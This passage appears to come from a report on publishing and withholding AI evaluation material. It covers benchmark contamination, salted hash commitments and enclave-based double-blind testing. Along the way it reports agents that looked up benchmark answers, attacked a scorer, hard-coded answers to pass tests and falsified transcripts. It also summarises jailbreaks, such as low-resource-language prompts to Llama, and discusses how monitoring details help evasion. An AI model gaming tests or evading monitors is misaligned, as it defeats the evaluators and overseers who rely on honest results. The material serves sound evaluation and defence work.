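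Tarnwick can name its second writers before either standard is final. Zhao recommends routinely comparing their records with the agent's, so that a missing email is found while people still remember what happened. The second writer should also keep only the fields that the decision rule needs, with limits on who can read them and for how long, because a full copy of everything Desk does would be another place customers' data could leak from.

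## Deciding what to publish and what to withhold

Tarnwick now has a certificate, a protocol, a test log and a working log. It decides what to publish by kind of material rather than by document, because a log may have a dangerous answer on one line and harmless scores on the next hundred. For each kind, it works out what harm publication could do and how good the evidence for that harm is, then looks for something safer that would still let an outsider check the claim.

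| Material | Possible harm | Evidence for the harm | What Tarnwick publishes instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous content, such as requests that got malicious software out of Desk | Attackers follow it as instructions | Good for software; indirect for biology and chemistry | Topic, number of items, scores, and who has seen the rest |
| Test items and answer keys | Later models learn them, and agents look them up | Strong that it happens; weaker on how much it changes scores | A random sample now, a salted hash of the rest, and old items once it retires them |
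| Scorers | Developers and agents aim at the scorer instead of the task | Moderate | The grading guide and code, without the answers |
| Details of safeguards and monitoring | Attackers plan around them | Mixed, since safeguards also fail when attackers don't know the design | The design and its failure rates, without thresholds or known gaps |
| Unpatched vulnerabilities | Attackers strike before the fix | Strong | A commitment now, and details after a fix or a deadline |
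| Weights and trade secrets | Rivals copy the product, or anyone runs it without its filter | Clear for weights; hard for outsiders to judge for trade secrets | Hashes and version numbers |
| Personal data in transcripts | Customers lose their privacy | Direct, because the data is in the log | Logs from invented accounts, and totals from real ones |

Totals such as 396 refusals in 400 requests have no row because they are nearly always safe to publish. Attackers can occasionally learn from a number that a particular attack works, but Tarnwick can usually deal with that by publishing the number later.

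### Test questions that models have already seen

Developers sometimes accidentally train models on published test questions, which researchers call contamination. The best-documented case involves SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI released in 2024. Each problem comes from a bug report in one of 12 open-source projects. The model is given the report and the code, and its fix must pass tests it isn't shown.

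*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The hidden tests for one problem required a parameter called "edit_only", which the problem statement didn't mention. GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from about version 4.1 of Django, the web framework that the problem came from.

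OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about every problem. GPT-5 knew the problem and the official fix, and had 15 turns to get the other model to recite details. A judge model rated how much each answer revealed, and in the worst cases a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the details away itself. Gemini 3 Flash recited the description and the fix, including line numbers, from a problem's ID alone. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment in the code word for word. All the models, including OpenAI's own, had seen at least some of the problems or fixes in training.

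OpenAI also found evidence that models do better on problems they have seen, but it doesn't quantify the effect or say how many of the 500 problems each model had seen. The audit therefore shows contamination, but readers can't use it to work out how many points to subtract from a score.

It is also weaker evidence for secrecy than it first appears. Hiding the benchmark would not have helped much, because the bug reports and fixes were public before anyone made a benchmark out of them, and GPT-5.2 could have learned about "edit_only" from Django's release notes even if SWE-bench had never existed. Tarnwick's staff wrote its 400 requests, so secrecy can still protect those requests. OpenAI likewise now favours tests that experts write privately, although they cost more.

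In the meantime, OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. OpenAI later reported that frontier models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It has since audited that benchmark as well.

An agent with web access can find a test question and its answer online, even if it never saw the test in training. Scale Labs calls this "search-time contamination". *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes a project that ran nine models on nine benchmarks and used a language model to search the logs for odd behaviour. On a benchmark of web-research tasks, this search found eight cases where an agent had located the official answer, either on Hugging Face or in a paper. Eight is few among the project's 21,730 runs, but nobody could have found them from the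 scores.

The logs also revealed a leak unrelated to the models. The benchmark for airline customer service came with an official agent, and some of the worked examples in the agent's instructions were actual test questions. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this after paying for the runs and discarded the results.

### Four ways to protect a test

Tarnwick can keep part of its test private. Suppose it takes the 372 requests that Desk refused every time, publishes 100 at random and withholds the other 272. A year later, Desk 4.0 refuses all 100 published requests but only 245 of the private ones (90%). If the 27 failures were spread at random over all 372 requests, they would all be private less than once in five thousand tries, so Desk 4.0 has probably learned the published ones. This works only because Tarnwick chose at random. If it had published the easiest 100, the same gap might mean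 only that the private requests were harder.

*ClawProBench* (2026), a benchmark for workplace agents, reports its held-out results separately for this reason. It also recommends labelling each submission by how much the system has been exposed to the tasks, so that readers don't compare a system that has seen them with one that hasn't.

A canary string is a unique random string that test writers put in every file. Developers can search their training data for it and remove any document that contains it, and researchers can check whether a finished model can complete it. OpenAI recommends strict adherence to canaries, but they depend on developers filtering their data. They also fail for text that doesn't contain the string, such as a blog post that copies a question without it, or Django's release notes, which never had one.

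Encryption stops programs that collect web pages for training data from reading published files. Kapoor and colleagues share all their agents' logs, which contain 2.5 billion tokens of calls to language models, in encrypted files that anyone can decrypt with a downloadable script. This works well for material that is safe for people to read but would spoil the test if models learned it. It would not protect Tarnwick's 28 dangerous requests, because an attacker could also run the script.

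With delayed release, Tarnwick replaces some of the requests each year and publishes the ones it retires. Readers can then judge whether last year's test was any good, which they couldn't do if it stayed secret. *ClawProBench* recommends rotating scenarios this way and retiring any that have leaked or that every system now passes. Tarnwick should withhold a retired request if it still gets Desk to produce malicious software.

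### Publishing the scorer

A scorer seems an obvious thing to withhold. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July did so mainly to learn how their scorer worked, and Kapoor and colleagues saw agents write plausible-looking answers directly into their programs to pass automatic tests.

But scorers are often wrong, and outsiders are good at finding the errors. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) reports four errors in agent evaluations, which its researchers found from public files without running any agents. Three were in the leaderboard that Kapoor and colleagues maintain. On the airline benchmark, the grader made general-purpose agents seem much worse than one built for the task. The leaderboard's maintainers reproduced the three errors and added disclosures within five weeks. If they had kept their files private, people would presumably still be citing the false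 airline result.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified points to a similar risk. Experienced engineers examined 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them (about 82). In one, the tests loaded a function called "get_annotation" that the problem statement never mentioned, so a correct fix failed if its function had another name, while a model that remembered the official fix would pass. Contamination and bad scoring therefore made each other worse.

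Tarnwick has more to gain than lose by publishing its grading guide, because readers can then object that half a malicious program shouldn't count as a refusal. During a test, though, the scorer has to run where Desk can't access it, and the answer key stays private as long as the questions do.

### Dangerous content

The harm is easiest to see with cyberattacks. According to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), Anthropic decided that its model Claude Mythos Preview was too good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities to release publicly, and gave it to roughly 50 organisations. Anthropic claimed in its announcement that the model had turned flaws it found in the Firefox browser into 181 usable attacks. Anyone with a transcript of that work could use those attacks against people who had not yet updated their browser.

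For biology and chemistry the evidence is less direct, because nobody will publish a recipe to test whether people use it. Waiting for the first case of misuse would be too late, the possible harm is far larger, and people can keep copies of a document after it is taken down. It is therefore reasonable to withhold the details even on fairly weak evidence, but much less reasonable to withhold all the information around them. A developer can still publish how many questions it asked, in which fields, how experts scored on the same questions, and how often the model refused.

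Someone outside the company should still see the details it withholds from the public. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI worked with the UK AI Security Institute between May and August 2025 on safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave the institute unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, models without any guardrails, internal policy guidance and access to its internal monitoring models. Publishing all of this would have been reckless, but knowing that the institute had it gives readers some reason to take the results more seriously than a company's own statement.

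### Should safeguards be secret?

Security engineers have a rule, usually credited to the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows its whole design but not the key. SHA-256 follows this rule. Its design is public, and people trust it largely because experts have spent years publicly trying to break it. A safeguard that works only while its design is secret can fail everywhere once the design leaks, and outsiders will have had no chance to report its faults beforehand.

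This rule would have Tarnwick publish everything about filter 1.8, which is risky because the filter has no key. A bank that loses a cryptographic key can make a new one in a minute, but if attackers learn which wordings get past the filter, Tarnwick has to retrain it, and the new version will have gaps of its own. Attackers with a copy of the filter could also try millions of wordings on their own computers without Tarnwick seeing the attempts.

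But secrecy hasn't protected model safeguards very well. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* describes a US government exercise in October 2024 in which about 40 researchers found 139 new ways around the safeguards of several AI systems in two days. One of the systems was Meta's Llama, whose weights are public, so this isn't a clean test of secrecy. Still, the users who got past ChatGPT's safeguards within a day had no inside knowledge. Secrecy seems to make attacks somewhat harder, but it also means that fewer honest people look for weaknesses.

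A sensible compromise is to treat a few details as the key, keeping them secret and changing them regularly. Tarnwick can publish that Desk has a filter, what it screens and how often it misses, while withholding the filter's weights, its thresholds and the list of current gaps. Monitoring can work the same way. Suppose Tarnwick's staff review one conversation in fifty. If they choose at random, an attacker who knows the rate still can't tell which conversations they will read. If they only read English conversations on weekdays, knowing this would help an attacker a great deal, and Tarnwick should fix the monitoring instead of trying to keep the pattern secret.

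Tarnwick should also give some testers the full design before they attack Desk, and publish the failure rate from those tests beside the ordinary one. If Desk refuses 99% of requests from people who know nothing about the filter and 60% from people who have studied it, buyers need both numbers, because they can't count on the design staying secret.

A detailed account of how Tarnwick monitors Desk could also end up in models' training data, just as test questions do. The agents that falsified their transcripts in July are only weak evidence that a model would use a published description of monitoring, but Tarnwick still has reason to leave out the details an agent would need to evade it.

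### Weights, trade secrets and customers' data

Nobody can take back weights once they are public, and anyone who has Desk's weights can run it without filter 1.8. The hash in Tarnwick's certificate reveals nothing about the weights but can help detect whether they have been swapped. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers swap a model's weights without notice while keeping the product name. An auditor with access to Tarnwick's servers can check for this by hashing the weights in use and comparing the result with the certificate. A customer without that access can't check unless the hardware proves to her which model it is running.

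Trade secrets are harder to assess, because only Tarnwick knows what its standing instructions are worth to a competitor, and it has an incentive to exaggerate. In a law-review commentary, Martinez adds that developers often use other companies' proprietary material under confidentiality agreements, so they may not be free to publish it. For any such redaction, it helps to ask what a competitor could build with the missing part. A competitor could copy Desk's instructions but could do very little with its failure rate.

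Deleting names from the emails in the working log won't be enough to protect customers. The same name may appear in the address, the attachment's file name, Desk's search of the staff directory and its message to another agent. *AgentLeak* (2026) is a benchmark for leaks of private data through the internal channels between agents, which people who read only the final output won't see. Whoever redacts Desk's log has to check those channels too.

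Logs that never had real customers in them are safer to publish. Tarnwick can give Desk an invented company with invented staff and release that log nearly whole, though it must still clean the files. *ClawProBench* uses made-up tasks, yet its release process removes file paths, login traces and details of the machines that ran the tests. For the real log, Tarnwick can publish totals and let an auditor read the entries.

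### Committing to a number without revealing it

Suppose Tarnwick runs a new batch of 300 trials with hidden instructions, and this time Desk forwards the payroll file three times. Tarnwick wants sixty days to fix the fault before attackers hear about it. Customers want to be sure that Tarnwick won't change the count from three to zero in the meantime.

Tarnwick could publish the SHA-256 hash of the sentence "3 failures in 300", but this would protect the secret for less than a second. There are only 301 possible sentences, from "0 failures in 300" to "300 failures in 300", and anyone can hash them all to see which one matches:

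```python
import hashlib

for k in range(301):
    guess = f"{k} failures in 300"
    if hashlib.sha256(guess.encode()).hexdigest() == published_hash:
        print(guess)
```

Publishing a hash of a short or predictable text can reveal the text, because anyone can hash the possible versions and look for a match. An answer key to twenty yes-or-no questions has 1,048,576 possible versions, and a laptop can hash all of them in seconds.

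The remedy is a salt, which is a long random string that Tarnwick joins to the sentence before hashing:

```python
import hashlib, secrets

salt = secrets.token_hex(32)          # 256 random bits, kept secret
text = salt + "|" + "3 failures in 300"
commitment = hashlib.sha256(text.encode()).hexdigest()
```

An attacker would now have to guess the salt as well, and it has about 10^77 possible values. Tarnwick publishes the commitment on 1 October with a promise to open it on 30 November, and keeps the salt to itself. On 30 November it publishes the salt and the sentence. Anyone can run the last two lines of the code and compare the result with October's commitment:

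```python
check = hashlib.sha256((salt + "|" + "3 failures in 300").encode()).hexdigest()
print(check == commitment)            # True if nobody changed the sentence
```

Tarnwick can't switch to "0 failures in 300", because it can't feasibly find another salt that gives the same hash.

The vertical bar between the salt and the sentence prevents a cheat. Suppose Desk had failed 13 times and Tarnwick had joined the salt directly to "13 failures in 300". Tarnwick could later claim that the 1 was the last character of the salt and that the sentence was "3 failures in 300". The joined text would be identical, and so would the hash. Tarnwick also needs a new salt for every commitment. Once it has revealed a salt, anybody can work out the result hidden in any other commitment that uses it by trying all 301 possible sentences.

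A dishonest developer can cheat more simply by publishing 301 commitments, one for each possible result, and opening only the one it likes. Tarnwick should therefore number its commitments, tie each to a registered test run, and open every one on its date. If Tarnwick misses a date, readers should assume the result was bad. An outside party also has to hold a dated copy of each commitment, or Tarnwick could create the "October" commitment in November.

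Salts are useful for the test file too. Tarnwick's 400 requests are too long to guess, but without a salt, somebody with a leaked copy could hash it and confirm it was genuine. If Tarnwick commits to each request separately, with its own salt, it can open the 100 requests it retires this year and leave the other 300 sealed.

People who redact logs often make the bare-hash mistake with names, replacing each email address with its hash. Anyone who has the company's staff directory can hash every address in it and compare the results with the log to identify the people. Random labels such as "person 14" avoid this, provided that the list matching labels to people stays secret.

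### Anthropic's ledger of undisclosed vulnerabilities

Anthropic has used commitments on a large scale since May 2026. Its Claude models search open-source software for security flaws, and the company can't publish a flaw until the software's maintainers have had time to fix it. Without the details, outsiders can't check the company's claim to have found thousands of flaws.

Anthropic's answer is a public ledger with one hash for each finding. According to Anthropic (2026), the ledger had 7,349 entries on 2 November 2026. The company had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 projects and knew of fixes for 629. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that an entry opens in stages, starting with only the hash and a date. Once Anthropic has sent its report to the maintainers, the entry also shows the finding's status, severity and date of discovery. The project's name and the type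 of flaw appear when the disclosure period ends. Readers can then usually download the full document, which includes the flaw's location and the steps to reproduce it, and check that it matches the hash.

The fields listed in Anthropic's instructions for that document don't include a salt. This probably doesn't matter for most entries, because nobody can guess a page of technical description character for character. However, Anthropic leaves a field empty when it doesn't know the value, and a document with many empty fields is easier to guess, which a random field would have easily prevented.

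The dates are a more serious weakness. Anthropic takes the "date committed" from its own records, and warns that it can be earlier than the date when it computed or first listed the hash. The ledger alone therefore can't prove that Anthropic knew about a flaw on a given day, but an outsider's copy can. Coopersmith (2026) quoted the dashboard's headline figure of 1,596 disclosed vulnerabilities in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, an email sent to a public mailing list on 23 May, the day after Anthropic announced the dashboard. Anthropic can't change that email. If somebody regularly posts the list of hashes in the same way, each hash will have a date that doesn't depend on Anthropic.

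Anthropic never removes a hash, which makes it harder to commit to many things and reveal only the successes. But it can withdraw an entry, for example because the finding was wrong or already known. If it does so before the reveal, readers only ever see the hash, the date and the word "withdrawn". Three of the totals in its November update were lower than a month earlier, which Anthropic said was mainly because many findings had turned out to be duplicates. It deserves credit for explaining the drop, but outsiders can't check the explanation for entries that stay closed.

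Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, tried to reconcile the figures about two months before that. The dashboard showed 421 fixed findings, but he could count only 202 in the ledger. The gap may have an innocent explanation, such as fixes in entries that Anthropic hadn't yet opened, but he had no way to find out. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability information, so he isn't a disinterested critic, but his arithmetic is easy to repeat.

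Outsiders can check a promise to disclose something on a certain date only if the developer updates the register on that date. In June VulnCheck counted 168 findings that would reach a 90-day deadline within the next 30 days. Garrity reports that Anthropic didn't update the ledger until late August. For weeks, anyone who relied on the ledger couldn't tell whether the company had met its deadlines.

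Keeping a flaw quiet also doesn't stop others from finding it. Garrity found 18 revealed flaws that already had a fix before Anthropic reported them. If other people could find those bugs, attackers could have found them too. So withholding needs a deadline, even though publishing before a fix is plainly dangerous.

### California's rule as a template

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which the governor approved in September 2025, requires developers of the most capable models to publish safety documents. According to the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025), developers may redact these documents only as far as necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with the law. They must describe the character of each redaction, justify it and keep the unredacted material for five years.

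Tarnwick is probably too small for the law to apply, but it can borrow the rule. Its certificate already lists what it withheld, why, and who can see it. An entry that follows the California rule would look like this, with the last four fields added for good measure:

```json
{
  "character": "exact wording of 28 requests and Desk's answers",
  "ground": "public safety",
  "justification": "these requests produced malicious software in the September test",
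  "original_kept_until": "2031-10-01",
  "published_instead": "number of requests, and how often each type succeeded",
  "commitment": "sha256:6d1f...a803",
  "available_to": "auditors under a confidentiality agreement",
  "review_date": "2026-12-30"
}
```

Readers can judge how much is missing from the description of the withheld material. "Some test details" could mean one line or the whole log, while "28 requests and Desk's answers" leaves little room for surprises. A fixed list of grounds for withholding excludes the most tempting one, that the material is embarrassing. Because the original still exists, a regulator or a court may one day compare the justification with the redacted text, and the commitment ensures that they will be checking the same original.

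The first ground, trade secrets, is the weakest because California lets the developer decide first what qualifies, and a company could claim almost anything it knows. Kilpatrick Townsend notes that the law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which should discourage a developer from redacting a document until it gives the wrong impression. Martinez points out that the redaction rule covers only published documents. The law separately requires large developers to send the state periodic summaries of the risks from using their models internally, and a developer shouldn't assume it can redact those too.

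### A study that was never published

The researchers' report on the exercise that found 139 ways around safeguards is the clearest example of material that stayed private for reasons outside any such list. NIST ran the exercise with Humane Intelligence, an AI safety organisation, at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. In *unofficial publication (2025)*, one of the participants confirms that the report was never published, and invites readers to draw their own conclusions from the date, January 2025, when a new US administration took office.

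NIST's reason for withholding the findings is less certain than the fact that it withheld them. The Decoder, citing a WIRED investigation, reports that several people familiar with the matter said NIST wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST staff member said that releasing similar studies had been "very difficult" under President Biden too. One anonymous participant blamed political hostility to work on diversity. NIST and the Department of Commerce declined to comment, so there is no official explanation.

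NIST may have had good reason to withhold some of the report. The researchers got Llama to give information about joining terrorist groups by asking in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati, and a list of the exact prompts would have helped people who wanted to misuse the model. But the researchers also found that some categories in NIST's own risk framework were too vague to use. That finding would not help an attacker, and companies around the world were trying to apply the framework. NIST could have published it, along with the number of successful attacks in each category, and withheld the prompts. Representatives of the tested companies attended the exercise, so withholding the whole report mostly hurt people outside those companies.

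### Spotting over-redaction

Readers can check whether the reason given for a redaction fits the kind of information removed, even though they can't see the information itself. If Tarnwick redacts the wording of an attack "for security", the reason makes sense. If it gives the same reason for redacting the number of successful attacks, readers should ask how an attacker would use that number, and why a delay and a salted commitment wouldn't be enough.

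She should also compare how much the company discloses about good and bad results. Suppose Tarnwick gives the exact score, the interval and the method for malicious software, where Desk did well, but describes the hidden-instruction results as "sensitive". The two tests are equally dangerous to describe, so Tarnwick is probably withholding the second set of results because they were worse. She should check older documents too, because a company that published a figure every quarter until this one has to explain what changed.

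Simple arithmetic sometimes reveals missing information, as it did for Garrity. If a report covers 400 requests but the published outcomes add up to 380, the list of redactions should account for the other 20. A redaction is also suspicious if the information is already public, or if it has no review date and nobody outside the company has seen the original.

The amount of text withheld is a poor guide to whether a report is honest. A report on biological weapons tests may have good reason to withhold nine-tenths of its contents, while omitting a single number from a page can be dishonest. A reader should still expect the biological report to include details that are safe to publish, such as the number of tests, who ran them and which outsiders have read the full version. If those are missing too, the danger of the subject doesn't explain the omission.

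## Testing a closed model without revealing the model or the test

Tarnwick can keep its test requests private because its own staff run the test. An outside evaluator has more trouble keeping hers private, because she has to send them to Desk, which runs on Tarnwick's servers.

Suppose an auditor has written 500 new requests for malicious software. If she sends them through an ordinary account, Tarnwick will see them in plain text, and they may end up in the training data for the next version of Desk. She could instead ask for a copy of Desk's weights and run the test on her own computers, but then Tarnwick would have to trust her not to lose its most valuable asset. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) say they know of no outside evaluator who has received an unprotected copy of a frontier model's weights so that a benchmark could stay secret.

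The usual compromise is a contract in which the developer promises not to log the requests. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (2026), by Isaac, Messing and Lum of Google, says such promises have long kept outsiders' prompts confidential. That may be true, but the auditor can't check it. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing methods protect evaluators' secrets particularly badly.

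Both sides could also give the model and the test to a neutral host. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes a service that NIST announced in July 2026. Some participants submit datasets, others submit models, and NIST tests the models on the datasets without letting anyone train on the data. The service starts with models that handle both images and text. This arrangement suits anyone who trusts NIST, but a foreign developer or government might not.

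### Inside a trusted execution environment

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a hardware-isolated area of a processor that keeps code and data private and can prove which code it ran. Tarnwick and the auditor can each put a secret into it without showing that secret to the other or to the cloud company that owns the machine.

The proof depends on secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each chip. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

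When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. The system also hashes each layer of software as it loads, from the firmware up to the test program. The auditor then asks for a signed report of these hashes, called measurements, before she sends any of her requests.

She checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates, and the measurements against those of the software she agreed to. The report must include the random number she sent with her request, so Tarnwick can't fool her with an old report. It also contains a public encryption key that the enclave has just created. She encrypts her 500 requests with this key, Tarnwick encrypts Desk with it, and only that enclave can decrypt them.

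The enclave now runs the test and signs the result. A simplified certificate for the run might look like this (invented, with a program as the grader):

```json
{
  "software_measurement": "sha256:4ab2...91e6",
  "firmware_version": "12",
  "system": {
    "model_hash": "sha256:9c41...e07b",
    "instructions_hash": "sha256:51fa...2d90",
    "filter_hash": "sha256:a6f3...0c57"
  },
  "test_code_hash": "sha256:d083...6f2a",
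  "requests_hash": "sha256:1e97...b3c8",
  "result": "471 of 500 refused",
  "nonce": "7d5e...a410",
  "chip_signature": "84e1...29bd"
}
```

The hashes of the model and the instructions match those in Tarnwick's September certificate, and the hash of the requests commits the auditor to her 500 requests. After the test, the enclave shuts down and the chip destroys the memory key.

A measurement shows only that the enclave ran some fixed program. To know what the program does, the auditor needs source code that she can rebuild into exactly the same file. She can leave the rebuilding to someone she trusts. If Tarnwick publishes the code but runs something else, one honest person who rebuilds it will get a different hash and can expose the swap.

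The agreed program must also be safe. Trask and colleagues give the example of an enclave that allows remote logins, where an administrator could change the code after the auditor has seen the report. The software therefore must not allow remote logins and must restrict outgoing messages. The hash describes the software as it loaded, so catching a later change would require a further check. Trask and colleagues speculate that if an advanced model tampered with its harness or sandbox, the hash would no longer match and the enclave would halt, but their remote-login example suggests otherwise.

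The restriction on outgoing messages makes it awkward to test an agent like Desk, which sends email as part of its work. Tarnwick would have to put an imitation mail server inside the enclave, and the auditor would have to judge whether Desk behaves the same way with it as with a real one.

### When each side also has secret code

Trask and colleagues use a standard puzzle to show why testing a model in an enclave is harder than comparing two numbers. In the puzzle, two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. They can agree on a short public program that compares the balances, check the program's measurement and send their balances to the enclave. To have Desk tested, Tarnwick has to supply the code that runs it as well as the weights, and it may not want the auditor to read that code. The auditor may also want to hide how she grades. But if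 she can't read Tarnwick's code, she can't rule out that it copies her requests and sends them out.

They solve this by limiting what the hidden code can do. Even a secret model's code consists of elementary operations from public software libraries, such as adding and multiplying tables of numbers. Tarnwick can show the auditor most of its code and black out the rest, while a checking program confirms that the hidden parts use only operations on an approved list. If nothing on the list can write to the network, the hidden code can compute Desk's answers but can't send the auditor's requests anywhere. The auditor can hide parts of her grading code in the same way. The enclave runs no code until both sides have approved it, and they agree beforehand who receives the result.

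### Attestable Audits

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues at the University of Cambridge, 2025) presents the most detailed public design. It requires each attestation to identify the model by its hash and to tie the result to an approved version of the test. The weights and test data must stay confidential. Anyone must be able to rebuild the evaluation environment, and no data may survive from one session to the next. A customer must also be able to confirm that an answer came from the audited model.

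The design has to withstand attackers who intercept, alter or fake messages, and attackers with physical access or administrator rights who copy the memory or roll the machine back to an earlier state. It doesn't cover attackers who only want to stop the test from running.

The developer can first have an enclave compress the model to make it small enough to test. The enclave certifies that the small version came from the large one. A second enclave then runs the test on the small version and publishes a signed result in a transparency log. Finally, customers also use the model inside an enclave, and each answer comes with an attestation that links the model, the request, the answer and the audit result.

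Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and sent it 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks. The enclave had no graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs language models, so they had to compress the model to 4 bits per weight. They compared it with the uncompressed model on a GPU:

| | In the enclave, compressed | On a GPU, uncompressed |
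|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on general-knowledge questions | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Speed, in tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |

By the prices in the paper's table, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as a GPU. The paper's headline figure for the enclave, 21.7 times, is actually the ratio for an ordinary processor without one. If Desk's 1,200 answers averaged 500 tokens, the September test would still cost only about $35 in the enclave.

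Speed is a bigger problem. The same test would take nearly four days in the enclave, compared with about 50 minutes on the GPU. The slower speed could also change the result. Tarnwick's protocol allows ten minutes and 20,000 tokens per answer, but the enclave produces only about 1,100 tokens in that time, and an unfinished answer can look like a refusal.

Schnabl and colleagues treat the audit of the small, compressed model as a valid approximation for the full one, and the two models' toxicity rates look similar. But the compressed model scored 7.5 percentage points lower on the knowledge questions, and under the conditions in Tarnwick's certificate it would count as a different model. A developer shouldn't use a compressed model to show that the full one *lacks* a dangerous skill, because compression may have damaged that skill.

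Newer enclaves include a GPU, so a model that fits on the GPU no longer has to be compressed. Schnabl and colleagues expected the overhead to fall to about five times. Trask and colleagues put it below 5%, but their figure comes from measurements published by NVIDIA, which makes the chips.

### From a public model to Gemini

The first trial between two organisations used nothing secret. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute tried the method in 2024 with software from OpenMined, a non-profit. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows from a public set of biology questions stood in for the institute's secret tests. With everyone on a call, agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, of which the machines needed 71 seconds. Anthropic could read the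 institute's evaluation code, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), and the researcher proposing the test could see the model's whole architecture. The trial was therefore mainly a rehearsal of how two organisations approve a test together.

In August 2026 Google DeepMind and four partners announced a pilot that tested a closed model with private prompts. Google ran the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in a GPU enclave on Google Cloud. MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks, supplied prompts from the reserve set of its AILuminate safety benchmark, which no model had ever processed. The prompts covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that works on auditing AI companies, encrypted the prompts, decrypted the answers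 and had its own staff grade them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second evaluation with its own private prompts about harmful content in Singapore's context.

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that, in a pilot coordinated with the PySyft software, neither evaluator could see Gemini's weights and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the answers.

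The partners published the method, the hardware and software they used, and a list of shortcomings, but not a safety score for Gemini or the number of prompts. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), summarising AVERI's own account of the pilot, reports that AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures. The pilot examined whether two organisations could keep their secrets during a test, and its published results don't show a customer whether Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is safe.

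The evidence that both sides' material stayed private is decent but weaker than the announcement suggests. Isaac and colleagues write that the enclave lets both sides "cryptographically verify" this privacy. But Trask and colleagues admit that rewriting all of Gemini's code with public operations would have been too much work for the engineers. AVERI therefore couldn't inspect all the code or check all of it against the approved list. It accepted this limitation and had to trust that Google hadn't written anything in the remaining code that would send the prompts out.

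AVERI also had to rely on Google to check the enclave. The source code of the enclave's operating system is public, but outsiders can't rebuild the exact files because the build uses private signing keys. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report. Enclaves normally protect their users unless the cloud company and the chip maker collude. Here Google owned the model as well as the cloud, so it was helping to certify that it couldn't read prompts it had the most reason to want. Nothing suggests that Google abused this, but an evaluator who distrusts a developer should still ask for an enclave on another company's cloud and a verifier that the developer doesn't run.

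The choice of model made the pilot easier. The model was about a year old, given the July 2025 date on Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025). According to MINT Research, Google called it the fastest and cheapest of its family on release. It ran on one GPU, while the largest models need many. Trask and colleagues name encrypted clusters of GPUs as the next step. According to the account of the 2024 trial, the timing of messages between such GPUs could leak information about a model.

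Legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing, as in 2024. For an ordinary test, an evaluator may reasonably decide that a contract is enough. The extra work makes more sense for a government whose test questions are classified, since it may not be able to show them to a company under any contract.

Enclaves might also give auditors access to more than a model's answers. Tinfoil (2026), a company whose enclave platform the project uses, describes a design by the Brussels think tank Pour Demain in which an auditor could record or alter some of a model's internal activity, while controls limit what data she takes away. Seth and Sankarapu's proposed pilot would need similar access.

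### What happens if the hardware fails

Researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in enclaves. Some attacks infer secrets from side effects such as timing, and others interfere with the enclave while it runs or tamper with how it uses memory. Manufacturers can fix some of these weaknesses with firmware updates. The attestation includes the firmware version, so an auditor can refuse to send her requests to an enclave running old firmware. The lowest layers of firmware are secret, so she can't inspect them and has to trust the chip maker that they are secure.

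An attacker who obtains the chip's secret keys could forge a report for a test that never took place. Schnabl and colleagues suggest guarding against a broken chip by running the audit on several makers' hardware, so that readers can choose which attestation to believe. But this puts the weights and the test in several places, and one broken enclave is enough to leak them. That risk is worth taking for a public benchmark but not for a secret biology test, because the auditor can repeat a test if its result was forged, whereas leaked questions can't be taken back.

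### Proving a score with mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a chip. It lets Tarnwick show that it carried out a calculation correctly while keeping some of the numbers secret, in this case Desk's weights. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies this to test results. A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that anyone can check without asking the person who made it any questions.

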